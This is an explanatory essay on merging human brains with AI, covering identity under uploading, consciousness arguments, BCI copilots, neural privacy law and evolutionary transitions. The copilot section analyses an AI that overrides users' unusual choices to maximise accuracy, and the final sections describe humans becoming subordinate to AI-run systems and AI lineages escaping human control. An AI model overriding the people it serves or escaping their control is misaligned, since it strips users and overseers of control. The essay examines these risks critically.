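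Gradual replacement can also lead to duplication. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher, imagined someone collecting a ship's old planks as carpenters replaced them, then building a second ship from them. Suppose Dave's surgeons keep each piece of tissue alive and assemble the pieces into a brain after 100 months. That brain might wake up. Its memories would be a patchwork, because the first piece came out eight years before the last, but a brain theorist would have good reason to call it Dave. Weber would presumably choose the man with the silicon brain, who has kept functioning throughout. So gradual replacement avoids Schneider's objection only if the surgeons discard the old parts, or if continuous functioning counts for more than original material.

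Chalmers is confident that gradual replacement is the safest kind of uploading, and reasonably confident that people would survive it. He leans towards thinking they would also survive a destructive scan, but says he would hesitate before having one.

### How much can an added module change someone?

An AI module that leaves the brain intact raises neither problem, because it creates no copy and removes no tissue. On the brain view, the person therefore survives whatever the module does to their character. On psychological theories, a module that rewrote most of someone's memories and values overnight could end that person's existence even if every neuron stayed in place. The brain view therefore implies that a person could survive drastic add-ons but not Dave's chips, and psychological theories imply roughly the opposite.

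In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit made the psychological test more exact. He called two people at different times directly connected if, for example, the later one remembers the earlier one's experiences, carries out an intention the earlier one formed, or still holds the same beliefs. The connection is strong if the number of these links over a day is at least half the number in nearly every actual person's daily life. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of these strong connections from day to day.

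Such a chain can add up to a very large change, so a continuity theory can limit how fast a module changes someone but not how much it changes them in total. If a module changed 1 per cent of someone's remaining original memories, beliefs and values each month, the change on any one day would be tiny. After 20 years only about 9 per cent of the originals would be left, yet the chain would be unbroken. Schneider describes a person who first adds an internet connection to the retina and extra circuits for working memory, is posthuman by 2060, and is a superintelligence by 2600. Chalmers thinks it is reasonable to say that such a person survives if each stage is continuous enough with the one before.

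Many people would want such a limit. Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, points out that parents would be about as horrified to learn that they would soon stop caring about their children as to learn that they would soon be unable to protect them. A parent who remained the same person after an enhancement, but no longer loved their children, would have lost much of what they wanted to survive for. Some patients with today's implants say that they feel like a different person, but they usually mean that their character has changed, which can happen without their becoming someone else.

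An added device could also help preserve a person's identity. Turner and Schneider suggest that a lifelog, a continuous digital record of someone's life, could strengthen psychological continuity by storing what the brain forgets. They are less sure a lifelog would help if identity depends on the story a person tells about their own life, because a complete record of events isn't a story.

Adding modules can turn into uploading even if nobody removes any neurons. Suppose someone connects their brain to artificial cortex in the cloud, as Kurzweil proposes, and over 30 years the cortex comes to hold nearly all of their memories and do nearly all of their thinking. Then the brain dies of old age. A patternist could say that the person has lost a small part of their mind, somewhat like a patient after a minor stroke. A brain theorist would say that the person has died and left behind a machine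 that holds most of their memories. Agar thinks the decisive event is when electronics become the main vehicle of someone's mind, and he treats this as uploading however gradually it happens.

### Does it matter who survives?

Parfit thought identity wasn't what people should care about. He imagined surgeons separating the two halves of a person's brain and putting them in different bodies, where each half keeps the original's memories and character. The two resulting people can't both be the original, because they are two different people, and neither has a better claim than the other. Yet the original hasn't suffered anything like an ordinary death. The original would have survived if only one half had been transplanted successfully, and Parfit saw no reason why the success of the other transplant should make the outcome as bad as death.

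He concluded that what matters is psychological connectedness and continuity with the right kind of cause, a relation he called R. R can hold between one earlier person and two later ones. On this view, Jake could, before the scan, look forward to the android's life without believing that he would be the android. The view offers less comfort to the man who gets up after the scan, because nothing he experiences from then on will become part of the android's life.

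Chalmers thinks an optimist's best reply to duplication is that Dave survives as both his biological self and his upload. This has practical difficulties, such as deciding which of them owns the house.

*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (2024) draws on Parfit to argue that transhumanists' theory of identity removes their usual reason for wanting to become posthuman, which is that they want to be there in the future. According to Parfit, personal survival matters in this way only if being the same person is a further fact, beyond any physical or psychological pattern. But transhumanists believe there is no such further fact, which is why they think a person would survive uploading.

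That conclusion doesn't follow if people have reason to want a successor who stands in relation R to them. A scientist who wants her research finished and her late husband remembered could get both from such a successor. She would still have less reason to merge than she thought, because relation R comes in degrees and a good student or a well-briefed AI could also finish the research. If she mainly wanted to see the result herself, Parfit's view implies that there is no deep fact about whether she would.

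### Would anyone be conscious?

All of this assumes an artificial brain can have experiences. If it can't, replacing Dave's brain would end in a machine that talks like Dave but feels nothing. Biological theorists think consciousness requires living tissue or something very like it, while functionalists think it requires only the right causal organisation, which silicon could have.

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, uses gradual replacement to argue for functionalism. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.) He imagines that he is watching a basketball game, with bright uniforms, a roaring crowd and a throbbing headache, while his neurons give way to chips that do the same jobs. Suppose that the all-silicon version at the end feels nothing. Then there are two possibilities:

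- Consciousness vanishes suddenly. Replacing a single neuron would switch off a whole field of experience, and putting it back would switch it on again. No other known law of nature works like this.
- Consciousness fades. Halfway through there is someone, whom Chalmers calls Joe, who sees faint pink where he used to see red and hears a distant rumble where he used to hear a roar. But Joe's chips do exactly what his neurons did, so he still describes bright colours and complains about the noise. He is rational and attentive, and yet wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing.

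Chalmers finds both possibilities very implausible, and concludes that the silicon version is conscious after all. He doesn't regard this as a proof.

Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, suggests a third possibility in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2025), which is that an experience may be a pattern of activity across the whole brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that it counts as brain activity. Early on, Joe definitely has the full, vivid experience. In the middle, it is indeterminate whether he has that experience, and he definitely doesn't have a fainter one. At the end, he definitely has none. Joe therefore never has a faded experience to be mistaken about, and there is no single neuron whose replacement ends the vivid one.

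A biological theorist can therefore resist the argument, but only by accepting that for perhaps years of Dave's treatment, there would be no fact about whether he was in agony or felt nothing at all. This is harder to accept than vagueness about what counts as a heap, because a doctor deciding whether to give Dave an anaesthetic would have no fact to base the decision on. Mogensen's reply also depends on consciousness being a brain-wide pattern, which some neuroscientists dispute.

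Another weakness is that Chalmers's argument covers only chips that do exactly what neurons do. Mogensen notes that some philosophers doubt whether anything except a neuron could do that. People who want to keep up with AI also want to think faster and better, so they don't want exact duplicates. A chip that runs thousands of times faster than a neuron affects everything around it differently, so the argument doesn't apply to it. Agar raises the possibility that consciousness has a speed limit. Much of what the brain does quickly, such as keeping a person upright, is unconscious, and thoughts that lasted a millionth as long might be too brief for anyone to experience.

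In *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation*, Wang (2026) rejects functionalism altogether. Mortal computation is processing that can't be separated from the particular hardware that does it, and so dies with that hardware. Wang argues that if consciousness is like this, uploading fails whether or not the upload is conscious, because an unconscious upload isn't worth becoming and a conscious one would be "it" rather than "me". The second claim is about identity as much as consciousness. It counts against scanning, but it applies to Dave only if Weber's account of how new parts become established is wrong.

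### Testing a chip from the inside

Schneider proposes an experiment to test whether chips can support consciousness. In her chip test, doctors temporarily suppress activity in a small part of a volunteer's brain that supports conscious experience and have a chip take over its function. The volunteer then reports whether anything is missing from their experience. If doctors can replace one area after another without the volunteer noticing a loss, there is good reason to think that the chips support consciousness. A single failure could be due to bad engineering, but if good engineers kept failing in the same way, silicon might be unable to support consciousness.

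*Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness* (Udell and Schwitzgebel, 2021) objects that the test can't reassure the people who need it. Someone who worries that chips can't support consciousness doesn't trust a fully silicon brain when it reports being conscious. But halfway through the test, the reports come from a partly silicon brain, and there is no obvious point at which they stop being trustworthy. The paper imagines a brain region that normally hosts the feeling of thirst. When the volunteer introspects, another part of the brain sends that region a query. A well-designed chip in its place would return the same answer, so the volunteer would sincerely report feeling thirsty whether or not they felt thirsty.

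A perfect duplicate would always pass the test, because it would affect the volunteer's speech exactly as the neurons did. The test could still catch imperfect chips, since volunteers might report a loss, as patients with brain damage often can. A chip that passed would be safer than an untested one, but the result would give someone who doubts that silicon can support consciousness little reason to change their mind.

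The problem is less serious if the AI is added to an intact brain. Schneider, in *Which AI’s Might be Conscious, and Why it Matters* (2025), sees no reason to think that systems like ChatGPT or Gemini are conscious. A person connected to one of them would presumably stay conscious, and the system would add to the large amount of processing the brain already does unconsciously.

### Agar's wager

Nobody can be sure that a person would survive uploading, so Agar treats it as a bet. He names the sceptical side after the philosopher John Searle, who imagined himself in a room with a rule book that told him how to answer written Chinese. His answers would convince a native speaker that he understood Chinese, although he didn't. Searle held that computers also follow rules without understanding.

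| | Computers can be conscious | Computers can't be conscious |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep the brain** | Alive, with modest enhancements | Alive, with modest enhancements |
| **Upload and destroy the brain** | Alive, with enormous enhancements | Dead, and replaced by a machine that feels nothing |

Agar thinks that even someone who is 80 per cent confident that computers can think should refuse. A 20 per cent chance of death is too high for people who would otherwise be healthy and, he expects, could live for a very long time with medicine that leaves the brain in place.

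Whether he is right depends on how good the enhancements are. Let *q* be the chance that the upload isn't conscious, *A* the value of the life someone would have if they kept their brain, and *C* the value of a successful upload's life. If death counts as zero, uploading is better on average when:

C/A > 1/(1 − q)

At a 20 per cent risk, a successful upload has to be worth more than 1.25 times as much as life with a brain. That is a modest requirement if uploading really makes people millions of times more intelligent. The calculation leaves out the risk that the upload would be conscious but be somebody else. If a person puts that second risk at 50 per cent, the total chance of survival falls to 40 per cent, and *C* has to be more than 2.5 times *A*.

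Agar answers that the difference in value is much smaller than the difference in intelligence. A one-in-ten chance of a million dollars and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a hundred million are worth the same on average, but most people would take the first, because the first million buys most of what they want. Similarly, modest enhancements would let people live longer, avoid disease and learn languages easily, and few people have desires that only a vast intellect could satisfy. *C* could even be lower than *A* if the upload stopped caring about the things the original person loved. Agar's argument is plausible for most people today, but someone who longed to understand all of mathematics might value a vast intellect more.

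In *Searle's Wager* (2011), the philosopher Neil Levy replies that people can't live by a rule against doing anything that might kill them, because it would forbid far too many actions, including crossing the road. Agar sometimes seems to claim that any doubt makes uploading irrational, and Levy's reply is a good objection to that claim. But it doesn't answer Agar's 20 per cent example, since nobody would cross a road with a one-in-five chance of being killed.

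If *A* is close to zero for someone who is about to die, almost any chance of survival is worth taking, and Agar accepts that uploading could be rational for the terminally ill. Once a few of them had uploaded, their uploads would insist that they were conscious and glad they had done it, but Agar points out that they would say this whether or not they were conscious.

He advises everyone else against replacing the parts of the brain that matter for conscious thought. Replacing a part that processes vision, or adding a module, could be a reasonable risk. Turner and Schneider reach a similar, provisional conclusion, and prefer biological enhancements to implants that replace brain tissue. But people who want to merge in order to keep up with AI may not be able to follow this advice. Chalmers thinks that matching the speed and capacity of machines will probably require them to give up their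 biological core entirely, and the theories differ most on whether a person would survive that step.

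## Would a person with AI in the brain still control their own actions?

On most theories of identity, someone who keeps their whole brain and adds an AI to it would survive, but they might not control their actions. A person controls an action if it would have gone differently had they wanted something else, and if they can stop it when they change their mind. Nobody yet has an implant with an AI that thinks for them, but the question of control already arises with interfaces in which an AI guesses what the user is trying to do, such as pick up a block, and helps them do it.

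### Sharing control with a copilot

UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes an AI "copilot" that helps people move a cursor or a robot arm with their brain signals. The four participants wore electrode caps, which are much safer than surgically implanted electrodes but pick up a much noisier signal. Three participants had no disability, and the fourth was a man paralysed from the waist down.

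Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, explain how the cursor version works:

1. The paralysed participant tries to move his left leg, his right leg or both legs, or keeps still.
2. A decoder turns these four signals into movement to the left, right, up or down.
3. The copilot looks at where the cursor is and how it is moving, and estimates how likely each target is to be the one he wants.
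4. It pulls the cursor towards the targets as if they were magnets, with a stronger pull from the likelier ones.

Participants had to reach one of eight targets and stay on it for half a second. According to the review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, the copilot let the paralysed man hit targets 3.9 times as fast, and the others 2.1 times as fast. Lee and colleagues found that the copilot didn't significantly shorten the time people took to reach a target. People still did most of the steering, and the copilot mostly helped them settle on the target once they got there, cutting the median time for this from 4.74 seconds to 0.05.

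The robot arm used a camera to find four blocks and four crosses on a table. When a participant steered the arm to within about 2.5 centimetres of a block, it picked the block up automatically. When the participant then steered it near a cross, it automatically put the block down. The supplement to the published paper, *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), gives the number of successes in a task where participants had to move a specified block to a specified cross. Picking up the wrong block counted as a failure.

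| Participant | Successes without the copilot | Successes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed man | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| First participant without a disability | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Second | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Third | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

The paralysed man still failed more than two-thirds of the time. He did much better in a longer task that let him correct his mistakes. Over seven attempts at moving all four blocks, he eventually got 93 per cent of them to the right place. Each attempt typically took about six and a half minutes.

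These results come from very few people. The team tested two other paraplegic volunteers for a day each but didn't continue with them because their brain signals didn't change enough when they tried to move their legs. Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer who wasn't involved, points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* that the study had only one patient and that its tasks weren't designed to resemble daily life.

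### Who moved the block?

Fernández thinks the copilot helps users without taking control from them, which seems mostly right for these experiments. The participant decided which block to approach and the AI closed the gripper, much as people decide to pick up a cup without deciding how to bend each finger. But on one attempt, he controlled where the arm went without controlling which block it took. The arm passed over the block he was supposed to pick up and took a different one a few seconds later.

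The researchers had told him which block to move, so they knew the arm had taken the wrong one. At home, only the user would know what they wanted, and a copilot might guess it partly from their habits. Lee and colleagues give the example of an arm that could fetch either a drink of water or a bag of crisps.

Suppose someone chooses water 90 times out of 100, and the brain signal identifies the choice correctly 70 per cent of the time. When the signal indicates crisps, there are two possible explanations:

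- The user wants crisps and the decoder has read the signal correctly. This happens in 7 of the 100 cases (10 × 0.7).
- The user wants water and the decoder has misread the signal. This happens in 27 cases (90 × 0.3).

Water is therefore still the better guess, so a copilot designed to be right as often as possible will fetch water whatever the signal. It will be right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for a device that simply followed the signal, but the user will have no control over it. In this example, the signal can change the outcome only if it is more than 90 per cent reliable.

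Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of control, because a copilot can achieve it by overriding people whenever they want something unusual. A better design would ask the user when the brain signal and the user's habits disagree, though this would be slower. Users could also decide how much help they get. *Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation* (Muelling, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2015) tested adjustable assistance with two people who controlled a robot arm through brain implants. The assistance let them do tasks they couldn't do before, and making it adjustable was meant to preserve their feeling of control.

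### What users say about their devices

That feeling isn't always a good guide. *Consent in flux* discusses interviews with nine users of brain-computer interfaces. One said she had stopped talking about what the robot arm did and started saying "I moved my arm." When a device made errors, users tended to blame themselves for not concentrating. This may be reasonable if the device only carries out commands. But if an AI picked the wrong object, someone with the same tendency might blame themselves and not notice that the AI had made the choice.

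Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive Neuralink's implant, told Kantrowitz (2024) in *Neuralink Patient Noland Arbaugh on His Injury, Selection, and Newfound Superpower* that he had felt like the same person the whole time. He also said that the implant sometimes detects what he intends and acts "before I even decide to move." An AI specialist who met him says in Magyar Hírlap's *Ő volt az első akinek beültették Elon Musk első agychipjét* (2026) that the cursor responded better when Arbaugh didn't think too hard about where it should go.

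There is a more ordinary explanation for this than the machine making his decisions. In The Debrief's *Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink’s First Brain Interface Recipient, Reflects on Neurotechnology*, the neuroscientist Julia Mossbridge says that unconscious processes lead up to people's decisions whether or not they have an implant. An interface that waited for the conscious decision would feel very slow.

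Mossbridge's explanation is plausible, but it doesn't cover people's ability to stop. Someone who starts to reach for the "send" button can often pull back in time. An implant that clicked as soon as it detected the preparation would take away that chance. Arbaugh was describing an impression, and he told Kantrowitz that he didn't know how quickly the implant responds, so we can't tell from his remark whether this happens to him.

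The most detailed testimony comes from people with epilepsy. For *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2017), Gilbert, Cook and colleagues interviewed six of the 15 people who had received an implant that predicted seizures. Electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded its activity, an AI learned each patient's warning signs, and a handheld device showed the risk of a seizure. Patients could then take medicine or get somewhere safe.

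Four of the six gained confidence or felt more in control. One of them said that he could push on and do what he wanted, which included playing cricket. A fifth ignored the warnings and carried on as before. The sixth became distressed, and her reaction was nearly the opposite of the most enthusiastic one among the four:

- Patient 6 had always hated her epilepsy. With the implant, she could bake and shower safely and make decisions without worrying about what might happen. She said of the device that "it became me."
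- Patient 3 had coped by pretending that she didn't have epilepsy. The device always seemed to be beeping and red, which made her feel sick all the time and different from everyone else. She became depressed and felt that she had no control over what she was going to do.

The implant only gave these women information, and no AI steered their movements. So a device can change how much control people feel they have without controlling what they do. Gilbert and colleagues warn that interviews can't show whether such feelings are accurate. Patient 6's feeling that nothing could stop her may have been as misleading as Patient 3's feeling of powerlessness. Six people from a single trial are too few to show how common either reaction would be.

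### When the device changes what someone wants

A future AI implant could weaken people's agency by changing what they want, making them dependent on its supplier, or letting others read their thoughts. Solving one of these problems may not solve the others. For example, an implant that kept every thought private could still stop working if its maker went bankrupt.

Some devices can change their users' wishes by stimulating their brains, though Neuralink's implant can't, because it sends no signals in. While doctors were stimulating the brain of a patient with Parkinson's disease, she began to cry and said that she was disgusted with life and no longer wished to live. When they asked why she was crying, she answered that everything was useless and that she felt worthless. Any depressed person might give such reasons, and nothing in her answers suggested that the electrode was the cause. The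 depression disappeared less than 90 seconds after the doctors stopped the stimulation.

Newer brain stimulators use algorithms to adjust the current in response to brain signals. According to *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026), this controls movement disorders better and causes fewer side effects. The paper also warns that intrusive stimulation threatens freedom of thought and psychological continuity. Suppose an AI adjusted someone's stimulation to keep them calm. A person with good reason to be angry with their employer might stop wanting to complain. They would still be doing what they wanted, and any arm or cursor they used would move exactly as they intended. But agency also includes the ability to form one's own aims, and the device would have interfered with that.

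One test is whether the person would approve of the change if they knew how it came about. However, the implant might alter their answer too. Doctors could ask before they switch it on, and again during breaks in the stimulation. Even then, it isn't obvious which answer should count, because a patient whose illness makes them hopeless may judge more clearly with the stimulation than without it.

### Depending on the supplier

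When threads slipped out of Arbaugh's brain, he assumed his part in the study was over, and he told Kantrowitz he cried on the way to visit Neuralink. The company's engineers restored his control of the cursor by changing the software. Scientific American's *What It’s like to Live with a Brain Chip* adds that he could no longer click, so the engineers let him select things by holding the cursor still for 0.3 seconds.

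The engineers helped him greatly, but probably nobody outside the company could have done it. Whoever controls an implant's software decides how its user's intentions become actions. An update could restore an ability, remove one, or give an AI copilot more weight in choosing between options. The user might never notice the last change, especially if they tended to regard everything the device did as their own action.

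Rita Leggett, an Australian woman, had the same kind of seizure-warning device as the patients Gilbert and colleagues interviewed, but later lost it. *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* describes how one warning gave her time to leave the hairdresser and get safely into bed. "We were calibrated together," she said of the device. "We became one." She felt like an entirely new person, with a self she could trust for the first time.

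Leggett wanted to keep the device, but had to have it removed after NeuroVista, the company that made it, ran out of money. She suffered lasting distress and felt that she had lost abilities the implant had given her. This seems to be the first documented case of such harm from removing a brain-computer interface. Her case shows that removal can do serious harm, but it isn't independent evidence about how often people become attached to these devices, because she took part in the same trial as the six patients and may be one of them.

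If Clark and Chalmers are right that a tool can become part of someone's mind, taking Leggett's implant was more like injuring her than repossessing a phone. But leaving it in her head wouldn't have been enough, because it needed recharging and would eventually have needed repairs that a bankrupt company couldn't provide. People with abandoned retinal implants already have this problem. Companies could set aside money for long-term support before a trial begins, or deposit their software and designs with someone able to take over.

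### Reading thoughts that nobody meant to share

Most speech implants require users to try to speak, which is tiring for people who are paralysed. Imagining the words would be easier, so Kunz, Krasa and colleagues tested whether implants could decode inner speech, the silent voice in which many people think. Their study, *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Cell, 2025), involved four people who had lost intelligible speech through ALS or a stroke.

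Imagined words produced much the same patterns of brain activity as attempted ones, only weaker. The researchers asked participants to imagine particular sentences and measured what share of the words a decoder got wrong:

| Vocabulary | Participants | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 3 | 14% to 33% |
| 125,000 words | 2 | 26% to 54% |

People chose to imagine those sentences, so decoding them didn't invade anyone's privacy. Kunz and colleagues also tested whether an implant could pick up private thoughts. They asked two participants to count shapes of a certain colour on a screen, without telling them to use inner speech. A decoder restricted to number words produced numbers that tended to rise as the count went on. When they asked participants to think about things such as a favourite film quote, the output was mostly gibberish, with an occasional plausible phrase. An implant can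 therefore detect fragments of private verbal thought in some circumstances, but it can't yet decode a whole train of thought.

The location of the electrodes also matters. In one participant, electrodes in a part of the brain that controls the hand picked up nothing usable about speech of any kind. Arbaugh's electrodes are also in a hand area, so they probably reveal little of what he says to himself.

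A decoder trained only on attempted speech can still pick up some inner speech, so a device could output words its user had decided not to say. Kunz and colleagues tried two safeguards. They trained the decoder to treat inner speech as silence, which worked well on recordings, but they hadn't yet tried it in live use. For devices designed to decode inner speech, they tried a password that keeps the device locked until the user silently says a keyword.

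In tests with one participant, the lock worked correctly 98.75 per cent of the time, or about one mistake in 80. If every mistake were a false unlocking and the device had to judge 400 private remarks a day, it would open by accident about five times a day. The real figure could be much lower, since some mistakes would be failures to open when asked, but the test was too small to establish this.

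Myle reports in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that Neuralink's implant can now turn a patient's imagined words into speech in the voice the patient had before becoming ill.

Neither safeguard protects users from whoever holds the recordings. A lock controls what the device outputs, but the inner speech may still be in the stored data, and a future decoder could extract more from it. Neuralink stores more of Arbaugh's brain data than it needs to move a cursor, according to Magyar Hírlap, and has promised not to do anything with the data without his permission. He told The Debrief that he doesn't feel he owns it, and that if he wanted to keep his future data to himself, he should leave the study. But he would then risk losing the support that keeps his implant working. It is hard for users to refuse their data to a supplier they depend on in this way.

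### The case that implants restore agency

Despite these risks, AI in the brain has so far largely given paralysed people more control. Before his implant, Arbaugh used a stick in his mouth to tap a screen, and someone had to help him into position first. He has since gone back to college. According to Business Today's *Neuralink’s first implant patient says brain chip helped him reclaim independence* (2026), he said at a summit in February that he had taken 22 credit hours and earned top marks. KAWC's *Neuralink brain implant gives Noland Arbaugh renewed purpose* (2026) adds that he is studying biology and wants to become a neuroscientist. The man with ALS who uses the speech implant from the University of California, Davis, works full time, according to Constantin.

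The people who speak publicly about their implants may be the ones who have done best. But critics can easily make the wrong comparison by judging an AI that guesses against perfect control. For someone who can't move their arms, the alternative is often a carer, who also guesses, sometimes wrongly, and can't always be there. A robot arm that fetches the right drink most of the time gives such a person more control over their day.

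A person can also depend on a tool without being controlled by it. People who need glasses to read still choose what they read. If someone understands roughly what an AI does for them, approves of it and can overrule it, relying on it may give them more agency than they had before. Leggett depended on her implant, but it made her freer, and the harm came from losing it.

This is a good argument for medical implants, but it is weaker for healthy people, who can already fetch their own drinks and would take on the same risks for a smaller gain. They might also find it harder to withdraw their approval over time. Someone who had let an AI do most of their planning for ten years might disagree with its plans but no longer be able to make their own.

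### What the law protects

In 2021, Chile became the first country to amend its constitution to require that the law protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. In 2023, its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American company that sells headsets for recording brain signals, to delete the data it had collected from a former senator. The amendment therefore affects consumer products as well as implants.

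UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls on governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, and to require explicit consent. It also advises against non-medical use by children and warns employers against using brain data to monitor productivity. The recommendation isn't binding, so it protects people only where governments turn it into law.

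In the United States, several states have added neural data to their privacy laws, each with its own gaps:

- Colorado (2024) requires consent before a company processes neural data, but only if the company uses the data, or intends to use it, to identify someone. Decoding a person's thoughts for another purpose may not count.
- California (2024) lets people limit what companies do with their neural data. It excludes anything a company infers from other sources, such as a guess about someone's mood based on how they type.
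- Montana and Connecticut passed their own rules in 2025, and Connecticut's apply from 1 July 2026. They cover measurements of the central nervous system, which includes the brain and spinal cord.

California and Colorado generally exempt clinical research data, which other rules cover, from their new protections for neural data. These protections therefore do more for people who buy headsets than for people like Arbaugh, whose implants are still experimental. In September 2025, three US senators proposed the MIND Act, which would direct the Federal Trade Commission to study how to protect neural data nationally.

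Daryl Lim, a law professor at Penn State, told The Debrief that neural data may need its own legal category, because it can reveal intentions and emotions as well as identity and health. He also thinks the FDA can judge whether an implant is safe and effective but isn't equipped to handle privacy, discrimination or freedom of thought, so several agencies would have to work together.

Even a complete law on neural data wouldn't stop a copilot from overriding its user's unusual choices, since the copilot could do that without sharing any data. It also wouldn't have helped Leggett, who needed someone to keep her implant running.

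## Could dependence on AI join people into a larger system they do not control?

People can depend on AI without having implants, and companies, courts and armies can depend on it too. If a whole society came to depend on AI, people could lose control of their future even though each of them could still switch off their own assistant. Evolutionary biologists and AI safety researchers have both described how this might happen. The biologists ask when partners that depend on each other become a single organism, while the safety researchers ask what happens to people once the institutions they live under can run without them.

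### How two microbes became one cell

Roughly two billion years ago, two microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium, began an association that produced the complex cell, the kind that makes up all animals, plants and fungi. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, points out that they didn't end up as equals. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which holds most of the cell's genes and regulates the rest of the cell. The bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy but can't live outside the cell. The archaeon lost its independence too, since nearly all complex cells need mitochondria.

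Biologists call this a major evolutionary transition in individuality. It happened when genes joined into chromosomes, when single cells formed bodies, and when solitary insects formed colonies. According to *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, once a transition is complete, the original units can reproduce only as part of the whole, and natural selection acts on the whole instead of on each unit. A liver cell that divided as fast as it could would leave more copies of itself for a while, but it might kill the body. So bodies that restrained their cells left more descendants.

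Dependence isn't enough for a transition. People depend on wheat, and modern wheat depends on farmers, but people and wheat still reproduce separately.

### When would humans and AI count as one individual?

In a 2025 opinion article in the journal PNAS, Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg, a biologist at the University of Montpellier, asked whether humans and AI could go through a transition of this kind. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists the early signs they see. AI already influences people's choice of partner, careers and access to education. People train AI, and AI changes how people behave. People who rely on AI for memory and decisions may find it harder to manage without it. In the future that Rainey and Hochberg imagine, people would supply energy and reproduction, while AI would be the hub for information, much as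 the nucleus is in a cell.

An evolutionary individual is a unit that varies, reproduces and passes on traits as a whole, so that natural selection can act on it. A composite of humans and AI would therefore have to meet three conditions:

- Variation: some composites differ from others in ways that affect how well they do.
- Reproduction: composites produce new composites, and not just new people or new software.
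- Heredity: the new composites resemble the ones they came from.

A person and a chatbot are far from becoming a single individual. Their partnership may differ from other people's, but it has no offspring, and the person's children will start with whatever assistant is on sale when they are old enough to use one. According to the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), Rainey doesn't predict that such a transition will happen. He wants people to be able to recognise one, which could be difficult because they might still think of AI as a tool.

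If a transition did happen, people might not be in charge. According to Rainey, nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees that the lineage that starts a transition will control the result. Humans could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate. Hochberg, however, quoted by the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, thinks the change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening," since in many earlier transitions the parts lost their autonomy but the result was a more complex and stable form of life. But a stable system can still be bad for the people in it, who, unlike mitochondria, have plans of their own to give up.

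Domestication is a milder precedent, which Mohseni cites as a relationship that benefits both species while giving one a great deal of influence over the other's breeding and care. For example, there are far more sheep than there would be without farmers, but farmers decide which ones breed.

### Rainey's three routes

Rainey describes three ways in which humans and AI might approach a transition.

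| Route | What happens | Does the composite reproduce? | Does it fit present systems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent AI | AI systems shape people's lives and improve through retraining, but have no offspring | No | Yes, broadly |
| AI lineages in partnership with humans | AI systems copy themselves, vary and evolve, and become tied to human partners | It could | No, though researchers have long studied software that evolves |
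| Inherited AI | Children receive AI systems derived from the ones their parents used | Yes | No, though parents already hand down devices and accounts |

Today's large language models broadly fit the first route. Companies retrain and update them, and the models don't reproduce independently. New versions keep improvements from earlier ones, which Rainey compares to Lamarckian inheritance, the old theory that animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives. Persistent AI can still affect how humans evolve, because it changes the conditions in which they live and raise children. Its effect would be much stronger if institutions let people have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system. Even then, only the humans would reproduce, so Rainey treats this as a borderline case.

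The second route most resembles the origin of the complex cell, because two separate lineages would join. AI systems would copy themselves with variations, the more successful copies would spread, and some AI lineages would form partnerships with people that benefited both. The partners' interests could still diverge, and Rainey expects that such partnerships would need policing, penalties or the freedom to choose another partner, as partnerships between species do.

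Rainey considers the third route the clearest candidate. Rainey had already described the basic idea in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023). Society could assign each child an AI device carrying algorithms from the parents' devices, without surgery or genetic engineering. If the parents' AI had learned to manage money well, the child's AI would start with that ability, and families would come to differ in their AI as they do in their genes.

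Natural selection on families would be extremely slow, though. Suppose 1 per cent of families had a kind of AI that led them to raise 10 per cent more children than other families, and their children always inherited it. Half the population would have it after about 48 generations, or some 1,200 years. AI companies release new models every few months, so they would have redesigned the AI thousands of times by then.

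Selection could act much faster on companies. They vary and compete, but they don't usually reproduce. Rainey points out that AI could change that if a company stored its routines, knowledge, and methods of training and decision-making in a system that someone could copy into a new setting. The copy would recruit its own staff and run much like the original. If one kind of company started as 1 per cent of the total and doubled relative to its rivals each year, it would make up half of all companies in less than seven years. Rainey expects such companies to select, train and keep people who comply with the AI's routines. An employee there could lose much of their control over their working life without any change to their brain.

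A company and its staff would probably never count as a single individual. According to *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, human societies may go through major transitions, but not transitions in individuality. One reason to agree is that employees don't share their company's fate. They can resign, and their children survive if it goes bankrupt.

Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, adds that an evolutionary individual need not be a cognitive one. Humans and AI could reproduce as a unit without thinking as one. People might therefore become parts of something larger without merging with a machine into a single mind.

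### Cancers that spread between animals

Rainey's example of transmissible cancers shows that an AI lineage wouldn't necessarily stay on humanity's side just because humanity produced it.

An ordinary tumour dies with the animal it grew in, but in dogs, Tasmanian devils and several kinds of shellfish, the cells of some tumours can pass to another animal and grow there. These cells descend from an animal's body but escaped the controls that keep cells working for it. They have since evolved over many generations as a separate, parasitic lineage.

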